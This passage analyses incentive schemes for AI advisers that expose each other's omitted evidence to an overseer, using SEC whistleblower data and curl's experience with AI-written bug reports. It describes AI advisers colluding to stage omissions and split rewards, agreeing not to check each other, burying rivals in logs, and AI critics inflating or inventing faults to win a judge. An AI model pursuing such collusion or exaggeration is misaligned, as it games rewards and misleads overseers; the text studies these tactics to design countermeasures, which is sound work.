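Two advisers can exploit any reward for exposing omissions by staging an omission. The adviser for approval leaves out the crash log, its partner immediately produces it, and they split the reward. The overseer makes the same decision as if the log had been in the file from the start. Under the proportional schedule, the partners would choose the most important log they could find, because it would earn the largest reward.

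If two advisers collude, their joint profit is the exposer's reward minus whatever the other adviser loses. A scheme can remove this profit by never letting the reward exceed the loss, for example by taking the exposer's payment from the adviser that hid a log. But there is good reason to reward the exposure of honest mistakes without penalising anyone, and colluding advisers can exploit this exception because an adviser that overlooks a log by arrangement looks exactly like one that misread it. A scheme that makes the exception should keep these rewards small and watch for exposers that find one particular adviser's mistakes suspiciously fast.

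Choosing the exposer at random also makes planting an omission less profitable. If an adviser has one accomplice among twenty possible exposers, and any of them would find the log, a planted omission worth 3.24 earns the pair only 0.16 on average. Even a small penalty for the omission would cancel that gain. This protection disappears if all twenty are copies of the same model, since they may all go along with the plan without needing to discuss it.

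Taking the payment from the adviser at fault also allows a less obvious kind of collusion. If two advisers expect to lose to each other about as often as they win, both can save effort by not checking each other's files for omissions. The overseer then sees neither the crash logs one is hiding nor the clean results the other is hiding. To detect this, whoever runs the scheme could remove a few important files and check whether the exposer notices, as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to test CriticGPT.

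An exposer can also create an omission without an accomplice. It could send its rival ten thousand logs an hour before the deadline, then expose the rival for omitting the one that mattered. The scheme should reward only the exposure of evidence that the rival produced itself or had time to read. It should also give no reward to an exposer that already had the log and kept quiet until the reward became available, since that exposer was hiding it too.

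### A schedule that mixes all three problems

The SEC's whistleblower programme, created by a 2010 law, is a large working example of paying people to expose what others concealed. It combines a threshold with proportional pay. If original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than \$1 million,

$$\text{award} = s \times \text{sanctions collected}, \qquad 0.10 \le s \le 0.30,$$

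and otherwise the whistleblower gets nothing. When several people qualify, they share an award in that range.

The award jumps at the threshold. Sanctions of \$990,000 bring no award, while sanctions of \$1,010,000, collected in full, bring between \$101,000 and \$303,000. But a whistleblower can do little to push a case over the threshold by exaggerating, because the SEC has to establish the violation and obtain the sanctions. The reward therefore depends on someone else's finding, as recommended in the table at the start of this section.

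Materiality also affects the percentage awarded. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the significance of the information is a critical driver of the share. Helping investigators and reporting through the company's own channels can also raise it. When the maximum award would probably be no more than \$5 million, the SEC usually starts from 30% unless there is a reason to pay less. This avoids arguments over percentages when little money is at stake.

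The programme also deals with some of the dishonest strategies above. A reward proportional to sanctions gives a whistleblower a reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, and another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. If a wrongdoer and a whistleblower stage a violation together and the wrongdoer pays the full sanction, the pair lose at least 70% of it, because the whistleblower's award is capped at 30%.

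Sanctions are an imperfect measure of the information's value, though. In one 2025 case, the information saved investigators a lot of time, but the whistleblower wasn't paid at that point because the SEC hadn't collected any money. Sanctions also depend on enforcement policy. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained about \$1.1 billion in monetary relief in fiscal 2026, down from a headline figure of \$17.9 billion the year before. Awards rose in the same year, presumably because they follow cases that ended earlier. If sanctions stay low, future whistleblowers will earn less for equally good information.

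The latest figures are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | about 27,000 | about 26,000 |
| People who received awards | 48 | 65 |
| Total awarded | over \$60 million | over \$158 million |

The average award rose from about \$1.3 million to \$2.4 million. Even so, Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees a continuing tendency toward less generous awards than in the blockbuster era.

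Hardly any tips lead to payment, and sending one takes almost no effort. About 12,000 of the 2025 tips came from just two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. So the SEC has to handle a large volume of tips even though it doesn't pay for volume. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually produce "compelling" cases. The annual totals show no surge, but there could still be one if those two people sent fewer tips in 2026.

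The SEC's main tool against time-wasters is a permanent ban from the programme, which it can impose on anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims. It banned five people in 2025. The rule does not cover tips, so someone who never claims an award could keep sending thousands of them.

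## Deterring advisers from inflating what a rival left out

Banning people who file frivolous claims, as the SEC does, deters exposers who have no evidence. An exposer who inflates relevance has a real log and exaggerates only how much it matters, so checking that the log is authentic doesn't help. AI critics trained to win a judge's vote have both invented faults and exaggerated real ones. The right deterrent depends on what the exposer exaggerated.

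### Four ways to exaggerate a real log

An exposer can overstate the likelihood ratio of omitted evidence, for example by claiming that a crash log is 4 times as likely with a faulty change as with a safe one. A record of past changes can show that this is too high. If the crash appeared in 15% of the faulty changes and 10% of the safe ones, the ratio is 1.5. The outcome of a single case isn't enough to show this, because changes with such a log often turn out to be safe whether the ratio is 4 or 1.5.

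An exposer can also overstate the stakes, usually by describing the worst possible result as if it were the likely one. In October 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, explains that this worst case requires several unlikely conditions to hold at once, and that an attempted attack would most likely just crash the program. The developers therefore rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical". Testing a claim about stakes requires listing the conditions for the harm and checking how often they hold.

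An exposer also exaggerates when it ignores offsetting evidence, such as a clean rerun of the test that crashed. If adding the rerun reverses the decision again, the exposer's claim is false. Stenberg describes a common version at curl, in which people report strange behaviour as a security flaw although the documentation already warns about it. The exposer deserves a penalty only if it had seen the offsetting evidence or could easily have found it.

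Finally, an exposer can treat silence as proof of concealment. It might say that the adviser reported no result for test 212, so the test must have failed. The test machine's records will show whether the test ran. Or it might say that the adviser left out a log, so it must have known that the change was faulty. The strength of that inference depends on the adviser's habits. If the adviser leaves out 80% of damaging logs and 10% of harmless ones, an omission has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the log being damaging. If the adviser writes short summaries and leaves out 99% of damaging logs and 90% of harmless ones, the ratio is 1.1 and the omission is nearly worthless as evidence. A count of the adviser's past omissions would distinguish these cases.

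None of these checks shows whether the exposer believed its own exaggeration. A scheme can penalise the error either way, as a scoring rule does, or reserve larger penalties for exposers who knew they were exaggerating, though this is hard to prove.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Invented evidence and inflated relevance usually occur together, but curl's developers saw invented evidence nearly disappear while inflated relevance persisted. In April 2019 the project started a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, through HackerOne. Over the life of the programme, researchers reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned over \$100,000, or about \$1,150 per vulnerability.

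The share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) classed about a fifth of that year's reports as "AI slop". Stenberg's slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) analyse an example in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was fictional and the crash never happened. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one real vulnerability in twenty reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for each vulnerability it confirmed.

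Stenberg tried several milder remedies before giving up on the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he asked bug reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Then, in January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026).

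The bounty ended on 31 January. When Stenberg announced this, he complained about invented reports and about people who "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad", which is a fair description of inflated relevance.

Reports fell sharply in February, when curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports, and they soon reached record levels. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of AI reports. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day. It took all of July off from vulnerability reports, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop*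 (2026) that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring.

Stenberg credits this improvement mainly to better tools, not to the end of the bounty. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as saying that HackerOne had changed almost nothing and that many other projects saw the same improvement. Bounties alone don't explain the original flood of reports either, because other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer while curl's volume was rising sharply. But real reports kept coming without a reward, presumably because AI had made them so easy to produce.

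Exaggeration outlasted the inventions. On 5 November 2026, curl received an email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software for security flaws, announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives his team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs at all
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the very flaw it warned about.

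Of the 45 findings, 41 described a genuine problem, but 36 of those 41 overstated what kind of problem it was. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is that the curl team had begun to demand more before calling anything a vulnerability.

The scanner had given 44 of the 45 findings the lowest severity rating, so each exaggeration was small but still enough to turn a bug into a vulnerability. And nobody was offering a bounty. Stenberg thinks AI systems are bad at judging where a bug becomes a vulnerability, and adds that people are too. Yet honest misjudgment ought to produce errors in both directions, and he says it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. (Selection may explain some of this, since people who think a flaw is harmless have less reason to report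 it.)

AI-written reports now often include a script that triggers the problem they describe. The script proves that the problem exists, which makes it much harder to make one up, but it doesn't show that any user will run into the problem.

### When an inflated claim pays

The simplest deterrent is to charge exposers for claims that the judge rejects. Let $b$ be the bounty for an accepted claim, $q$ the probability that the judge accepts an inflated one, $c$ the cost of filing it and $d$ the penalty for a rejection. An inflated claim pays when

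$$q\,b - (1-q)\,d > c.$$

With $b = 10$, $q = 0.3$, $c = 0.5$ and no penalty, an inflated claim earns the exposer 2.5 on average. The average return becomes negative when the penalty exceeds $(3 - 0.5)/0.7$, or about 3.6.

The same formula applies to honest exposers, with different numbers. Suppose finding and filing a log that matters costs 1.5, because important evidence takes longer to find. The table shows how large a penalty this allows.

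| Share of honest claims the judge accepts | Penalty at which honest claims stop paying | Penalties that stop only the inflated claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 | None |
| 40% | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.2 |
| 60% | 11.3 | 3.6 to 11.3 |
| 90% | 75 | 3.6 to 75 |

In the first row, the judge accepts honest and inflated claims equally often. Any penalty large enough to stop the inflated claims also stops the honest ones, and the honest exposers drop out first because they spent more on searching. With these costs, if the judge accepts 30% of inflated claims, it must accept at least 37% of honest ones for any penalty to deter only the inflated claims. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how well the judge can tell the two apart. Honest claims that are hard to explain, such as a subtle interaction between two logs, are most at risk of being deterred. Likewise, companies that stopped accusing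 rivals of withholding prior art may have dropped true accusations along with false ones.

A penalty for rejection also makes persuasion more valuable. If exaggerating the importance of an important log raises its chance of acceptance from 60% to 70%, the exposer gains $0.1 \times (b + d)$. This gain is 1 without a penalty and 1.4 with a penalty of 4. Exposers will file fewer doubtful claims but have more reason to exaggerate the ones they file.

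A refundable deposit is a penalty that the scheme collects in advance, so it never has to demand payment afterward. At curl's 2025 rates, a report had a 5% chance of earning about \$1,150, for an expected payout of \$57. A deposit of just over \$60 would have made the average report unprofitable, even if writing it took no effort. A researcher whose reports were right half the time would still have expected to earn more than \$500 from each.

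People kept suggesting such a fee to Stenberg. He objected that handling international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. These problems mostly disappear for an AI exposer whose reward is a number in training. But Stenberg also noticed that many people who sent in worthless reports believed they were helping. Someone who thinks a report is 90% likely to earn \$1,150 will willingly deposit \$60. In the formula, $q$ has to be the exposer's own estimate, so a deposit deters only those who know how weak their claims are. Training can teach an AI exposer to recognize its weak claims over thousands of cases, whereas most people reporting to curl had never sent it a report before.

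### Whistleblowers and false reports

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) studies a similar trade-off for employees who report their employers. In its model, a firm decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what the firm did and decides whether to report it, and a court that sometimes makes mistakes reaches a verdict. The employee receives a reward $R$ if the court convicts the firm and pays a sanction $f$ if it acquits.

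If there are no other costs, an employee gains by filing a report whenever the odds of a conviction are greater than $f/R$. To encourage true reports and discourage false ones, the ratio has to satisfy

$$\text{odds of convicting an innocent firm} < \frac{f}{R} < \text{odds of convicting a guilty firm}.$$

For example, if the court convicts 80% of guilty firms and 20% of innocent ones, the odds of conviction are 4 and 0.25, so the sanction can be anywhere from a quarter of the reward to four times it. If the court convicts 60% and 40%, the sanction has to be between about 0.67 and 1.5 times the reward. When the sanction is too small relative to the reward, employees report innocent firms as readily as guilty ones, which gives firms less reason to obey the law. When it is too large, nobody reports and every firm in the model breaks the law.

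One solution in the basic model is to set the sanction equal to the reward. This works because Buccirossi and colleagues assume that the court is wrong less than half the time about innocent firms and less than half the time about guilty ones. Demanding stronger proof is less reliable because it lowers the odds of conviction for both, so it may silence honest whistleblowers before it stops dishonest ones. Only a more accurate court makes it easier both to encourage honest reports and to deter dishonest ones.

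Employers may also retaliate in ways the law can't prevent, such as delaying a promotion. This harm enters the model the same way $c$ enters the formula for exposers. If the reward and the sanction are both 10 and retaliation does the employee 3 units of harm, the employee expects to gain from reporting only when the chance of a conviction exceeds 65%. A court that convicts 60% of guilty firms would then receive no reports. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the reward has to exceed the sanction when retaliation is likely. An AI exposer could face retaliation too, if the rival responds to every exposure by searching the exposer's own files for something to complain about.

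False reports don't seem to have troubled American whistleblower programmes much. FREE Policy Briefs, a series on economic policy, mentions only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reports. The contrast with curl in 2025 makes sense, because an American whistleblower risks prosecution for perjury and gets paid only after the authorities win a case, whereas a curl reporter usually risked nothing worse than losing an account.

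But the false reports in the model accuse innocent firms, whereas an inflated claim about a log exaggerates real evidence, so a judge will probably accept it more often than a fabrication. If the judge accepts 60% of inflated claims, a penalty equal to the bounty no longer deters them. With both set at 10, an inflated claim earns 6 − 4 = 2 on average, well above the filing cost of 0.5.

### Making the exposer name a figure

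A penalty for rejected claims punishes exposers who fail to persuade the judge. A better penalty would depend on the gap between what an exposer claimed the log was worth and what it was actually worth, but that requires a claim precise enough to score. Before the decision, the exposer would have to state which action the log should change and by how much. For example, the exposer might claim that the log should turn approval into rejection because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.31, and that it is worth 8.46. Someone with no stake in the reward would later compare these figures with the record of past changes, a replay or the eventual outcome. An exposer who inflated the ratio would then be penalized even if the judge had believed the claim.

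The penalty should apply to understatement as well as overstatement. An adviser who exposes an omitted log and is penalized only for overstating its significance will understate it to be safe, and the overseer will then give the log too little weight.

The main weakness is that the score may be inaccurate. Suppose the exposer predicts that approvals will fall by 15 percentage points in a replay, when the true fall is 10 points, from 90% to 80%. With 200 runs of each version, the measured fall has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 5-point exaggeration is well within the usual margin of two standard errors. It would take about four such predictions to reliably detect a habit of exaggerating by this much.

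Scoring by replay also rewards an exposer for predicting the judge's mistakes. If the judge overreacts to the words "memory error", an exposer who reveals a harmless memory error scores best by predicting a large fall in approvals. Comparing the claim with past changes avoids this, but only for types of evidence common enough to have a record.

The person scoring the claim also must not see the exposer's figure, because a scorer who has just read "0.31" may settle on a number close to it when data are limited.

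### Letting the accused adviser answer

The accused adviser knows its own files, so it is well placed to supply offsetting evidence. If a clean rerun exists, the adviser can produce it immediately. It can also show that it never ran the test whose result it is accused of hiding. A right of reply is therefore a good remedy for one-sided evidence and for accusations based on silence.

It does less about an overstated ratio. The adviser will argue that the log means nothing, a ratio of 1, just as predictably as the exposer will argue for 4. An overseer who compromises on 2 will reject the change, although the correct ratio of 1.5 would have supported approval. The adviser's exaggeration cancels the exposer's only if both exaggerate by the right amount.

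Replies also take time. If a claim takes 0.5 units of time to make and 2 to answer, every claim leaves the rival worse off, even if the judge rejects it. Opposed advisers may find this worthwhile even without a bounty. Penalizing exposers for the time spent answering rejected claims removes the advantage, but that is another penalty that depends on the judge's verdict. A length limit on claims is simpler. Stenberg finds AI-written reports far too long regardless of the problem, and asks reporters to begin with a few plain sentences about what is wrong and what harm it could do.

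Since late October 2026, curl has handled reports of minor flaws in public, and the team will reconsider a severity rating if anyone makes a convincing argument against it. This spreads the work of replying among more people, but the replies may not be balanced, because the person who found a flaw usually cares more about a high rating than anyone else cares about a low one.

### Asking someone with nothing to gain

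A neutral assessor could estimate the evidential weight of a log from the log itself and the record of past changes, without reading either adviser's argument. This is the most direct remedy for an overstated ratio, and the other remedies need a similar estimate whenever they compare a claim with the truth. If there is no record for that kind of evidence, the assessor has to guess too, but has no motive to guess high.

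An assessor with no stake in the reward may still want to reduce their workload. curl's maintainers earn nothing by rejecting reports, but each rejection saves them from writing and publishing a security advisory. Stenberg says he aims to decline more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users. That may well be the right standard, but an overloaded assessor has a motive to reject borderline claims whether or not they matter, and an exposer with a good claim can lose the reward as a result.

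curl has an outside check on this. Confirmed flaws receive a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known vulnerabilities, and curl assigns its own numbers. If it refuses one for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign it. Stenberg gives this as his reason for not dismissing all minor vulnerabilities outright. An AI scheme could similarly allow appeals to a second assessor, preferably a different model, since a copy of the first would tend to repeat its mistakes.

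### Auditing a few claims thoroughly

Assessing every claim carefully may be too expensive. An *audit* is a costlier and more reliable check of a sample of claims, with a larger penalty for those that fail. Suppose the scheme charges nothing for ordinary rejections but audits a random 5% of accepted claims. With the same figures as before, an inflated claim is worth

$$0.3 \times (10 - 0.05\,D) - 0.5,$$

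where $D$ is the penalty for failing an audit. The result is negative when $D$ is more than about 167.

Penalizing failed audits treats honest exposers much better than penalizing rejected claims, because the penalty depends on the auditor's accuracy instead of the judge's. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of honest claims, and the audit wrongly fails 2% of the honest claims it examines. An honest exposer then loses an average of 0.1 per claim, compared with 1.4 under a rejection penalty of 3.6. Even if the judge accepts honest claims no more often than inflated ones, the honest exposer earns about 1.4 after its search costs.

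But the auditor has to estimate how much the log should have changed the decision, which might mean inspecting the software in a sealed test environment or collecting data on hundreds of similar crashes.

A penalty of 167 is also almost 17 times the bounty, and the exposer has to be able to lose that much. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that fines likewise can't exceed what a whistleblower owns, and argue that large rewards therefore require criminal sanctions. An AI system in training has no such limit, but it learns slowly from rare penalties. An exposer with 20 accepted inflated claims has a 36% chance that nobody has audited any of them, and by then the habit may be well established. It would be better to audit most claims early in training, using old software changes with known histories, and to reduce the rate later.

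### Limits on claims and records of accuracy

A limit on the number of claims forces an exposer to choose among them. If it can make only three claims per decision, each trivial claim takes the place of a better one. Stenberg listed customisable requirements, such as rate limits, among the features a good reporting system should offer.

If an exposer can claim for only three omissions, however, the accused adviser can exploit the limit by leaving out ten important logs. An exposer can also get around the limit by packing many files into one claim, just as a single email can announce 45 vulnerabilities. Counting omissions as one claim if, and only if, they concern the same point would mostly solve both problems.

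A more flexible rule would let the exposer continue until the judge has rejected three of its claims. An exposer whose claims succeed 30% of the time could then make 4.3 claims on average, and one with a 90% success rate could make 30. This rewards accuracy without payments, but a judge who can't recognise an honest claim will silence good exposers as quickly as bad ones.

A record of an adviser's accuracy across many cases can reveal exaggeration too small to detect in any one of them, but it is less useful if the adviser can abandon it. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this meant little to new users, who could open another account. For AI exposers, the record should be attached to the model, so that all copies share it. The developer can still release a new version with a clean history, so new versions should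 start with little credibility.

An exposer could also build a good record with little effort by making, say, twenty accurate claims about minor logs, and then make one exaggerated claim about a decision with much higher stakes. Weighting each past claim by the value of the decision it concerned makes this strategy harder.

Overseers should base the discount on each exposer's own record instead of applying one discount to everybody. Suppose exposers typically claim a ratio of 4 when the true ratio is 1.5, so the overseer divides every claimed ratio by about 2.7. When an honest exposer correctly reports a ratio of 4, the overseer treats it as 1.5 and approves a change worth −8.46. Honest exposers would then have to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

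The record also has to reflect the value of each claim. OSS Scanner's confirmation rate of 11% in November was below curl's average for the year. But two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported the flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code, which Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time. An overseer who ranked sources by the share of their claims that succeeded would have put this one below the average reporter, but weighting each claim by its value would have put it near the top. Even so, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings remained so trivial.
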